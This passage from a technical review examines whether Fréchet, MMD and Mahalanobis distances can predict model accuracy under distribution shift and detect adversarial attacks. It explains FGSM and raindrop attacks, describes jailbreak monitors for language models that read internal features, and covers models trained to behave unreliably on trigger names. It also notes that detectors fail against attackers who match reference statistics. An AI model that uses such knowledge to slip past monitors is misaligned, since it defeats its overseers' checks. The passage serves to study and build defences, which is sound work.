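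They did this for a classifier of handwritten digits, using 3,000 altered sets, and for another that sorts photographs into 12 classes such as bus, dog and bottle, using 1,600 sets. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both. A value of −1 would mean that, of any two sets, the one with the larger distance always had the lower accuracy.

However, the altered sets within each task all showed the same objects in the same proportions, and differed only in their backgrounds and in the mix of six alterations. The correlation therefore shows that, within one family of changes, a model tends to make more errors on sets with a larger distance.

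Deng and Zheng then predicted the accuracy on five collections that other researchers had gathered. They used the straight line and also a small neural network, which received the distance, the mean features and a summary of the covariance matrix.

| Collection | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
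| Photographs (PASCAL) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Photographs (Caltech) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |

The straight line's predictions were within 6 points of the true accuracy on three collections and about 14 points too low on the other two. Of the three photograph collections, Caltech had the highest true accuracy but the lowest predicted accuracy. Its pictures are easy to classify because each shows one clear object against a plain background. But the classifier was trained on cluttered photographs from COCO, so the plain backgrounds produced a large distance. Deng and Zheng suggest that the neural network predicted accuracy better because it had learned to recognise plain backgrounds from the other statistics.

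### Why a distance can mislead

Suppose a roadside classifier receives two features of each vehicle, length and brightness, and labels it a car or a bus. Cars and buses are equally common. On the length feature, cars average −1 and buses average +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The classifier labels a vehicle a bus whenever length is above 0 and ignores brightness. If the features are Gaussian, it is right 97.7% of the time.

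| Change in the live inputs | Fréchet distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.7% |
| Brightness rises by 5 | 25 | 97.7% |
| Length rises by 1 | 1 | 75.0% |
| Cars average −2 and buses +2 | 0.89 | Over 99.9% |

The change with the largest distance doesn't affect the classifier's answers. A much smaller shift in length, perhaps from a new zoom setting, moves the average car to the boundary, so the classifier mistakes half of the cars for buses. The last change has nearly the same distance but makes the vehicles easier to tell apart. Accuracy can also fall while the distance stays at zero. If the road authority decides to count minibuses as buses, the images stay the same but some of the old answers become wrong.

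Most directions in feature space also have no effect on a real classifier's predictions. The class scores are typically weighted sums of the features, and the predicted class depends only on the differences between scores. With 12 classes there are 11 independent differences, so at most 11 directions affect the prediction. ResNet-50, the network behind Deng and Zheng's photograph classifier, has 2,048 features at that layer, and the Fréchet distance counts movement in all of those directions equally.

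The correlation of −0.91 is still possible because one kind of damage probably moves the features in both relevant and irrelevant directions, so stronger damage increases both the distance and the errors. A different kind of change can move the features in a different mix of directions, and then the same relationship between distance and errors no longer holds.

### Tests on unfamiliar kinds of shift

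Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this on 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted a straight line that predicts the loss of accuracy from a distance, using photographs with artificial noise, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression. They then applied the lines to three groups of images:

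- photographs with other artificial damage, such as blur;
- six collections with natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames;
- ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs that its makers chose because they mislead ImageNet classifiers.

They compared the distances with estimates based on confidence, which is the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen class. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. This is usually too optimistic, so they proposed using the drop in average confidence instead, which they call the difference of confidences. Suppose a classifier is right on 76% of clean images with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence on new images is 65%. The simple estimate of its accuracy on the new images is 65%, while subtracting the 15-point drop in confidence from 76% gives 61%. In the main version,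 they also fitted a line to this drop, as they did for the distances.

The table shows the average error of each prediction, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Prediction from | Other artificial damage | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | About 9 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
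| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

For artificial damage, the Fréchet distance was as good as any other method, even though the kinds of damage were new. On natural shifts, its error tripled, and it did slightly worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting, but it was still twice as accurate as assuming that nothing had changed. The MMD, which in this study is only the distance between the two mean feature vectors, did about as well as the Fréchet distance on natural shifts, so including the covariances brought no clear benefit there.

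How well these methods predict accuracy depends heavily on which shifts are used to fit the line. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines to natural shifts and predicted accuracy on two groups of artificial damage, predictions from the Fréchet distance were off by 5.6 and 4.5 points, while those from the difference of confidences were off by 7.0 and 9.6. Confidence is therefore not always the better predictor. On ImageNet-A, none of the methods gave a prediction close to the actual accuracy.

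Deng and Zheng also had mixed results when they estimated accuracy as the share of images on which the model's confidence exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the typical error was 1.5 points on photographs, lower than with either of their regressions, but 18 points on digits. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the error on photographs to 7 points. Finding the best threshold requires labels.

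Each line also has to be specific to one classifier. When Guillory and colleagues plotted all 12 classifiers together, the Fréchet distance appeared to have almost no relation to the loss of accuracy. For ResNet-18 alone, the relation was much stronger. One reason is that each network's features have their own scale, which affects the distance but is unrelated to accuracy.

Some of the new collections contain only 30 or 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the team computed each distance using only clean images from the classes in that collection. An engineer monitoring a live model usually lacks the labels needed to make this adjustment, and a change in the mix of classes would then raise the distance too.

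### Galaxies and tabular data

A study of radio galaxies found an even stronger correlation, but it tested how the choice of unlabelled training data affects accuracy. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 65 labelled galaxies and a large pool of unlabelled ones. They varied the pool by removing galaxies below a certain apparent size, and measured the Fréchet distance between the pool and the labelled collection. The classifier's accuracy fell as this distance grew, with a correlation of 0.92 in magnitude.

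The team always measured accuracy on the same labelled test set, which came from the same collection as the training labels. The result therefore shows that an unsuitable pool of training images harms the classifier, not that a finished classifier makes more errors on distant inputs. The size limit also changed the number of galaxies in the pool and probably the mix of classes. The results were so noisy that the team averaged 30 training runs. They concluded that the distance was not robust enough to replace training and testing a model.

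With tabular data, such as medical or financial records, the relation can disappear altogether. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 prediction tasks in which a model meets a new group, such as patients with another type of insurance. They measured the Fréchet distance between the familiar and the new group in a classifier's features, and found no clear relation with the loss of accuracy. Five of the tasks show how far apart the two can be (the losses are for tuned models based on decision trees):

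| Prediction task | Fréchet distance | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home loan | 0.73 | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | 4.06 | 14.5 |
| Correct answers in a tutoring program | 1,137 | 34.5 |
| Unemployment | 13.4 million | 1.3 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 47 billion | 3.4 |

These distances come from different classifiers trained on different data, so comparing them has the same scale problem as pooling the 12 image classifiers. The comparison shows that a distance from one task can't be interpreted in another, but it doesn't test a line fitted within a single task. Gardner and colleagues also chose only tasks on which accuracy changed, which excluded harmless shifts.

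A second distance, based on optimal transport, did no better. The only measure that tracked the loss of accuracy was the change in how common each outcome was. For example, the share of borrowers who fail to repay may differ between the two groups. The correlation between this change and the loss of accuracy was about 0.7, but an engineer needs labels to measure the change directly.

### Large shifts that did no harm

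Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, looked for harmless shifts in traffic forecasting. They used two ready-made forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without further training. They examined three shifts in each of three road-sensor datasets: from weekdays to weekends, from rush hour to quieter hours, and from one group of sensors to another.

They measured shifts in the raw readings with the difference in means, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein-1 distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other, without squaring the distances. They didn't test the Fréchet distance or shifts in the models' own features, so the results apply to the Fréchet distance only indirectly.

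In seven of the nine shifts (six with other ways of grouping the sensors), both models forecast as well as before or better. In all three collections, the shift to quieter hours had the largest Wasserstein-1 distance, yet forecast errors fell by 28% to 55%. In one collection, the shift to weekends had the smallest of the three distances, but Chronos-2's errors rose by 29%, mostly because of Saturdays. Over all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and the change in error was −0.47, which could easily be chance with so few shifts.

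Some of these shifts look harmless only because quiet roads are easier to forecast. A simple historical average also does better on quiet roads, and when Bishi and colleagues compared the models with it, the correlation was 0.02. The result also depends on how error is measured. In the collection with the difficult weekends, Chronos-2's errors in quiet hours fell when counted in vehicles but rose by 63% relative to the amount of traffic.

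A large shift can be harmless because these models standardise their input. Before forecasting, they subtract the average of the recent readings and divide by their standard deviation, then reverse both steps afterwards. Suppose the recent readings are 40, 50 and 60 vehicles, the forecast is 55 and the true value is 58. If every reading were 100 higher, the model would process the same standardised numbers and forecast 155, and the true value would be 158. The error is 3 in both cases, although the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of readings is 100. The overall level is therefore like brightness in the example of cars and buses.

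A distance on the standardised readings didn't predict the errors either. Standardising removes the harmless changes in level and scale, but the distance still doesn't reflect the order of the readings, and a forecast depends on their pattern over time.

### Using the regression in practice

A regression of accuracy on distance is most useful when an engineer knows which faults to expect. For a roadside camera, these might be fog, blur and a darkening lens. The engineer can add each fault to labelled images at several strengths, measure the distance and accuracy at each strength, and fit a line. The altered sets should be the same size as the live windows, because the finite-sample bias raises the distance for smaller sets. To test the line, the engineer can leave one fault out of the fit and check how well the line predicts accuracy under that fault.

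The line is valid for only one version of a model. Retraining changes the features, so the engineer has to measure the distances again and fit a new line. The engineer also can't tell from the line when a new kind of shift appears. Deng and Zheng point out that their method would produce an accuracy estimate even for images from entirely different classes, where the estimate would be wrong.

Labelling a few live inputs is a good way to check the model's accuracy. If an engineer labels 100 inputs chosen at random from the affected period, the measured accuracy will differ from the true accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points on average. Guillory and colleagues tested several label-free predictions on natural shifts, and all of them had larger errors. The distance and the average confidence take little compute, so the engineer can calculate them for every window and use them to help decide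 when to pay for labels.

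## Can the distance detect adversarial inputs?

A tiny adversarial change to an image can alter its features a lot, so a distance computed on features might reveal an attack that a person would miss. Researchers have tested this mostly on whole sets of attacked inputs, and detecting single attacked inputs has proved harder.

### Attacked medical scans

Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, tested a Fréchet distance on attacked medical images. Instead of Inception features, they used 464 radiomic features, which are calculated from a scan with fixed formulas and include its average brightness and how often particular grey levels occur side by side. They computed these features on the original scan and on filtered copies that isolate coarse or fine detail, then rescaled each feature by its mean and standard deviation in the reference set. FRD is the logarithm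 of the square root of the Fréchet distance on the rescaled features. The logarithm and the root don't change which of two sets scores higher.

The team used seven collections: MRI scans of the brain, breast and prostate, CT scans of the brain, and X-rays of the chest, the knee, and bones and joints generally. For each collection, they trained two classifiers on 1,750 images to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a brain scan shows a tumour. They then attacked 750 test images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

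$$\tilde x = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on image $x$, which is high when the classifier's answer is wrong. The derivative shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign, so it moves nearly every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The weakest attack moved pixels by one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Such changes are hard for people to see, but they usually fooled the classifiers.

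Measured against the training images, FRD was almost always higher for the attacked images than for the same images before the attack, and it usually rose further as $\epsilon$ grew. The team report that FRD typically responded more to the weakest attack than almost all the other distances they tested, which included FID and KID. They suggest that the filtered copies may be the reason.

The published curves don't show how large these rises were, because the team rescaled each distance to run from 0 to 1 over its plotted range. A rise from 5.00 to 5.01 would look the same as a rise from 5 to 50. So one can't tell from the curves whether FID, KID or FRD would have been good enough for an alarm.

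The test was also easier than monitoring, because the clean and attacked sets contained the same 750 patients' images. Suppose the distance has a standard deviation of 0.05 between sets of clean scans from different patients, and an attack adds 0.02. Comparing the same scans before and after the attack could show the rise every time. In monitoring, each window contains different patients, so the ordinary variation between them would usually hide the rise. The attacked sets also contained no clean images, which would have diluted the effect.

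### Tests on handwritten digits

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, published distances in their original units for both attacks and ordinary alterations. They compared the pixels of MNIST digits directly, without a feature extractor. One of their two distances was the MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The other was the energy distance, which uses plain distances between points in place of the kernel's similarities:

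$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-y\|-\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|-\mathbb{E}\|y-y'\|$$

The table gives averages over sets of 1,000 digits. The published energy distances are far from zero even for clean digits, so only the change from the first row is informative.

| Digits | What changed | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| FGSM, weaker | Pixels moved by about 18 steps of 255 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
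| FGSM, stronger | Pixels moved by about 70 steps of 255 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | Image moved across the classifier's boundary | 0.524 | 186.3 |
| JSMA | About 20 influential pixels | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| Attack on a decision tree | About 1 pixel | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| Mirrored | Left and right swapped | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Blurred | Fine detail smoothed | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampled | Detail removed | 2.159 | 102.7 |

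The attacks that change few pixels hardly affected either distance. JSMA, which searches for the pixels that most influence the classifier's answer, raised the MMD only from 0.105 to 0.140. The stronger FGSM attack gave the largest MMD of any attack, but blurring and subsampling, which were not chosen to fool a classifier, gave larger ones. Any MMD threshold low enough to catch an attack would therefore also flag the blurred digits.

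The energy distance ranks the sets differently. A threshold of 140 would catch both FGSM attacks and the attack on the linear classifier, and none of the three ordinary alterations would exceed it. But the team gave no measure of random variation for these values and tested only three ordinary alterations. Another harmless change, such as thicker pen strokes, might well raise the energy distance.

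Grosse and colleagues also ran a statistical test based on the MMD. They compared a sample of attacked inputs with a clean sample of the same size, using 10,000 resamplings to test whether the difference was significant at the 5% level. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test found a difference in all 200 repetitions. The next table shows how many attacked inputs this required. It also covers Android apps, which a model classifies as malicious or harmless, and blood serum measurements used to detect breast cancer.

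| Attack | Digits | Android apps | Blood serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | Not run |
| Attack on a decision tree | Not detected with 500 | 50 | 50 |

These numbers are small partly because every input in the attacked sample was adversarial and partly because some of the changes were large. The FGSM result for digits used the 70-step version, while the weakest attack on the medical scans moved pixels by one step. The app features were yes-or-no properties, but some attacks produced values in between, which the team acknowledge are easy to detect without a statistical test.

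Later studies reported that the MMD test failed to distinguish adversarial from natural data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, attribute this to how researchers had used the test, and give three reasons:

- The Gaussian kernel captures too few kinds of difference. They replace it with a deep kernel, which computes similarities with the help of a trained network.
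- Researchers had neglected test power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. They adjust the kernel to make this probability as large as possible.
- Adversarial inputs may not be independent of one another, for instance when an attacker makes several from the same photograph. The usual resampling assumes independence, so they use a method that doesn't.

With these changes, the test detected the attacks. This is evidence that the two kinds of data do have different distributions, but the result still applies only to sets of inputs. The test also used a kernel tuned to find differences, which may detect harmless differences just as well.

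### From a set to a single input

An alarm for a window doesn't identify which inputs to reject. One might try to solve this by shrinking the window to a single input, with feature vector $f$. The window's mean is then $f$. Its covariance matrix is zero, because one point has no spread. (The usual sample formula would divide by zero here, so one has to set the matrix to zero directly.)

Let the reference set have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$. In the Fréchet formula, the trace of the window's covariance is zero, and so is the square root of $C$ times a zero matrix. What remains is

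$$\mathrm{FD}=\|f-m\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(C)$$

The second term is the total variance of the reference features, which is the same for every input. The Fréchet distance therefore ranks single inputs by their Euclidean distance from the reference mean. Correlations between the reference features and differences in their variances no longer affect the ranking. For clean inputs, $\|f-m\|^2$ averages $\mathrm{tr}(C)$, so their average Fréchet distance is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(C)$, not zero.

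In the earlier monitoring example, with 64 uncorrelated features of variance 1, a fault displaced every input by 5 units in the same direction. The squared distance of a clean input from the mean averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the displacement adds 25 on average. If 1% of clean inputs exceed the alarm threshold, the monitor will catch a little over a third of the displaced ones. For a window of 1,000 displaced inputs, the same fault raised the Fréchet distance by more than 700 standard deviations.

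The window does so much better because the differences between individual inputs largely cancel in its average, while a shared displacement doesn't. But an attack may displace inputs in different directions. An attack on a classifier of cars and buses pushes the cars towards the buses and the buses towards the cars, so the two displacements partly cancel in the average of a mixed window. Detection may therefore work well on sets but poorly on single inputs, or the other way round.

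The Mahalanobis distance is a common alternative for single inputs:

$$D^2=(f-m)^\top C^{-1}(f-m)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean along each principal axis, in units of that axis's standard deviation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. An input at (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, but an input at (0, 1) is ten standard deviations away, which would be extremely rare for a Gaussian.

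| Input | Squared Euclidean distance | Single-input Fréchet distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 100 | 200.01 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 101.01 | 100 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the ordinary input as more suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance ranks the two inputs correctly, but it needs a good estimate of the small variances, which is difficult when there are many features and few reference inputs. If $C$ is singular, the formula can't be used without a correction.

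The research group EleutherAI tested the Mahalanobis distance on adversarial images in an exploratory experiment. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was about 0.8 on a standard classifier's internal features, depending on the layer, but no better than guessing on a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes.

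An AUC of 0.8 is too low for a useful alarm if attacks are rare. If the clean and adversarial scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 13% of the adversarial images. If 100 of 100,000 images were adversarial, the monitor would catch about 13 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

A plausible explanation for the failure on the robust classifier is that robust training makes a network's features less sensitive to small changes in the image, so an attack moves them less. Similarly, tiny alterations that had raised ordinary FID into the thousands hardly affected the robust version of FID. If this explanation is right, the distance works best on the models that are easiest to fool. EleutherAI also tried a score based on how much parts of the network contribute to its answer, which did slightly better than chance on the robust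 classifier.

The group mainly experimented on language models it had trained to answer correctly when some names appeared in the prompt and by an unreliable rule when others did. The task was to recognise the second kind of prompt. This is a different problem from detecting an attack, but the results are relevant to whether a monitor should score single inputs or sets. Scoring each prompt by its Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUC of 0.87, while a score that also used the covariance of the whole batch of test prompts reached 0.94. A monitor can therefore score inputs one at a time, but it can do better by waiting for a batch.

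Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in which normal prompts vary most lowered the average AUC from 0.87 to 0.80. DriftLens similarly keeps only 150 principal axes. The drop in AUC suggests that such a restriction can discard useful evidence, although it was measured on a different task and kind of model from DriftLens's.

Grosse and colleagues also tried their kernel test and several simple outlier rules on single inputs, and found that many were unreliable on data with so many dimensions. They turned to a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On the digits, it put over 99% of FGSM images and 84% of JSMA images in that class. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. This method needs examples of attacks for training, unlike a distance from a clean reference set. They note that later attacks, which take more computation, defeated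 their approach.

### Whose features should the monitor use?

The attacked model's own features are a natural choice because an attack changes the model's score far more than random noise of the same size does. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is +1 or −1. FGSM moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that pushes the score the same way, so the score changes by $10{,}000\,\epsilon$. If a coin toss determines each direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes by only $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,\epsilon=100\,\epsilon$, a hundredth as much.

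Suppose a second network computes a score from the same pixels with weights unrelated to the first network's. The attack's directions are effectively random for this network, so its score changes by about $100\,\epsilon$. A monitor that extracts features with the second network could miss the attack.

Real networks are related because they learn from similar photographs, so an attack on one may also fool another. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, using a version of FGSM that takes many small steps. They computed changes of at most 16 per pixel value, on the 255 scale, that fooled Inception-v3 on every image. The same changes fooled six other networks, three of which had undergone adversarial training, only 16% of the time on average. These are error rates rather than distances, but they suggest that most of the displacement is specific to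 the attacked network.

In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, then trained a diffusion model on the results so that it generated new digits that also fooled the classifier. They trained six versions, in which adversarial digits made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training images. They then computed the class-aware Fréchet distance between each version's output and the real digits, using 128 features from the attacked classifier. The distance rose with each increase in the share of adversarial digits. Beerens and colleagues explain that one would expect the classifier's features to change, because the attacks target that classifier.

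The paper doesn't repeat the measurement with an independent extractor, which would have shown how much the choice of features matters. It also groups the generated digits by the requested digit, but a monitor knows only the class that the classifier predicts, which is usually wrong for an adversarial input.

Features that are independent of the attacked classifier can still detect an attack that leaves visible or statistical traces in the image. Radiomic features, for example, responded to FGSM. This attack changes neighbouring pixels by the same small amount, often in opposite directions, which creates a fine texture that a normal scan may not have. If the radiomic features are measuring that texture, random noise of the same size could also raise FRD. An attack that changes only a few pixels, or changes pixels smoothly across the image, might escape detection.

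An independent extractor can also serve several models, and a weakness in one of those models doesn't automatically affect the extractor. But the extractor has weaknesses of its own, such as the one in Inception that allowed the noise images to reach an FID of 1.05.

### A low distance as proof that an attack looks natural

Some researchers treat a high distance as a sign of an attack, while others cite a low one as proof that their adversarial images look natural. Liu and colleagues trained a GAN to add raindrops to a photograph, as if water had landed on the lens, that would mislead a classifier. When they had full access to the classifier, the raindrops fooled it 88% of the time, averaged over six networks.

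To measure how natural the images looked, the team used a collection of 1,119 scenes, each photographed with and without real raindrops. They randomly split the scenes into two halves and added adversarial raindrops to the clean photographs in the first half. The FID was 34.03 between these images and the real raindrop photographs in the second half, and 33.28 between the real raindrop photographs in the two halves. Because the ratio of these distances, 1.023, is close to 1, the team conclude that the adversarial raindrops have almost the same distribution as real ones.

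This evidence is weaker than it looks from the ratio. Two random halves of one collection have a true distance of zero, so the 33.28 comes entirely from finite-sample bias, with only about 560 images per half. This bias is smaller when the images are less varied, which could offset a real difference between the adversarial and real raindrops. The GAN also trained on the same collection, so its output might match new raindrop photographs less well.

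The team found a trade-off between attack strength and resemblance. As they trained the GAN to fool the classifier more strongly, the ratio rose from 1.023 to 1.180. Stronger attacks on medical scans also usually gave larger distances.

The low distance for raindrops and the high distance for attacked scans are compatible because the reference sets differ. The raindrop study compared its images with other raindrop photographs, while the study of scans compared attacked images with clean ones. A roadside monitor might give a high distance for both adversarial and real raindrops if its reference set contains only dry-weather photographs, and a low distance for both if the set includes plenty of rain.

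In *Latent Magic*, Zheng (2023) argues that FID isn't suitable for evaluating adversarial images. An attack that targets Inception changes the features that FID uses, so the value no longer reflects how different the images look. Zheng also objects more broadly that adversarial images are meant to look like the originals while lying outside their distribution, so a distance between distributions can't measure the visual resemblance. Zheng instead compares each altered image with its original, using a formula based on local brightness, contrast and structure, and combines the result with the loss of accuracy.

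Both objections are convincing when the distance is used to judge whether an image looks natural. The same two properties are useful for detection, because a monitor should respond to damaged features and to inputs outside the usual distribution, even when a person sees nothing wrong. Zheng's alternative requires the unaltered original, which a monitor never receives.

### An attack or a new scanner?

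An attack detector also has to avoid flagging inputs that change for reasons other than an attack. Konz and colleagues tested how well single-image scores detect a change of scanner. They scored each new breast MRI scan by its Euclidean distance from the mean of a reference set of scans from GE machines. With radiomic features, the score separated Siemens scans from GE scans at an AUC of 1.00. A threshold exceeded by 5% of the reference scans flagged every Siemens scan and about 5% of new GE scans.

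With Inception features, the AUC was 0.43, so the Siemens scans were on average slightly closer to the reference mean than new GE scans were. With features from a network trained on medical images, it was 0.35. The radiomic features are therefore much better at detecting this change, so they are a poor choice for an alarm meant only for attacks. The curves were rescaled, so we can't tell whether an attack raises FRD more or less than a new scanner does.

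A new scanner can also make the model less accurate. A network that outlines the breast in GE scans scored 0.88 on new GE scans and 0.75 on Siemens scans, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct outline. An alarm would have been justified, but the right response would be to adapt the model rather than look for an attacker.

Illness can also raise the score. When the reference set was images of healthy breasts, radiomic features separated images containing cancer from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.95. A hospital that starts to receive more cancer patients could therefore trigger the same alarm as one that installs a new scanner.

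Real raindrops make the distinction even less clear. Liu and colleagues sprayed water on a sheet of glass, held it in front of a camera and filmed pictures on a screen for five seconds each while moving the glass. Nobody had designed the drops to fool the classifier, but at least one frame misled it for 92% of general photographs, 54% of Chinese road signs and 59% of German ones. A monitor meant to prevent errors should raise an alarm for these drops, but the same alarm would be false if the monitor were meant to catch attackers.

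Monitors for language models face the same problem. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse to give. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the Mahalanobis distance from a model's internal features to the centres of two groups, one for harmless instructions and one for malicious ones. The features of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with the harmless group at first, then drifted towards the malicious group as the model wrote its answer. The team don't treat closeness to the malicious group as proof of malice, so an alarm only triggers a second check, in which a language model judges the text.

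Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found that detectors based on internal features also often flag harmless questions that contain safety-related words, such as how to make a bomb-shaped cake. A new scanner can cause similar false alarms in a monitor of medical images.

A control experiment could show whether a distance responds to attacks in particular. For medical scans, it would need at least five kinds of window:

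| Window | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clean scans, familiar scanner | Normal variation, from which to set the threshold |
| Clean scans, new scanner | Response to an innocent change |
| Familiar scanner, random noise | Response to noise of the same size as the attack |
| Familiar scanner, attacked | Response to the attack |
| New scanner, attacked | Whether an attack adds anything to the effect of the scanner |

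The random noise would move each pixel by the same $\epsilon$ as FGSM, but up or down with equal probability, chosen separately for each pixel. All the windows should have the same size and the same share of sick patients, but different patients. The distances should stay in their original units. One would also record the classifier's accuracy in every window, since a change that raises the distance without causing errors may not deserve an alarm.

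If random noise raises the distance as much as the attack does, the monitor is detecting noise. If the new scanner raises it more, no single threshold can flag the attack and accept the scanner. The hospital knows which machine made each image, so it could then build a separate reference set for each scanner from trusted scans, but it can't do this for changes it doesn't know about. Grosse and colleagues' mirrored, blurred and subsampled digits are a partial version of these controls, and the MMD failed them.

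Running two extractors side by side might help distinguish an attack from other changes, such as a new scanner. The calculation with 10,000 pixels suggests that an attack will displace the attacked model's features much more than those of an unrelated network, whereas a new scanner could well affect both. A large distance for the model and a small one for the unrelated network would point to an attack. None of the studies described here tested this combination, and it would work less well for attacks that transfer between networks. Even a detector that passes every control can fail against an attacker who knows how it works, because adversarial inputs whose statistics match those of the reference set won't raise the distance.
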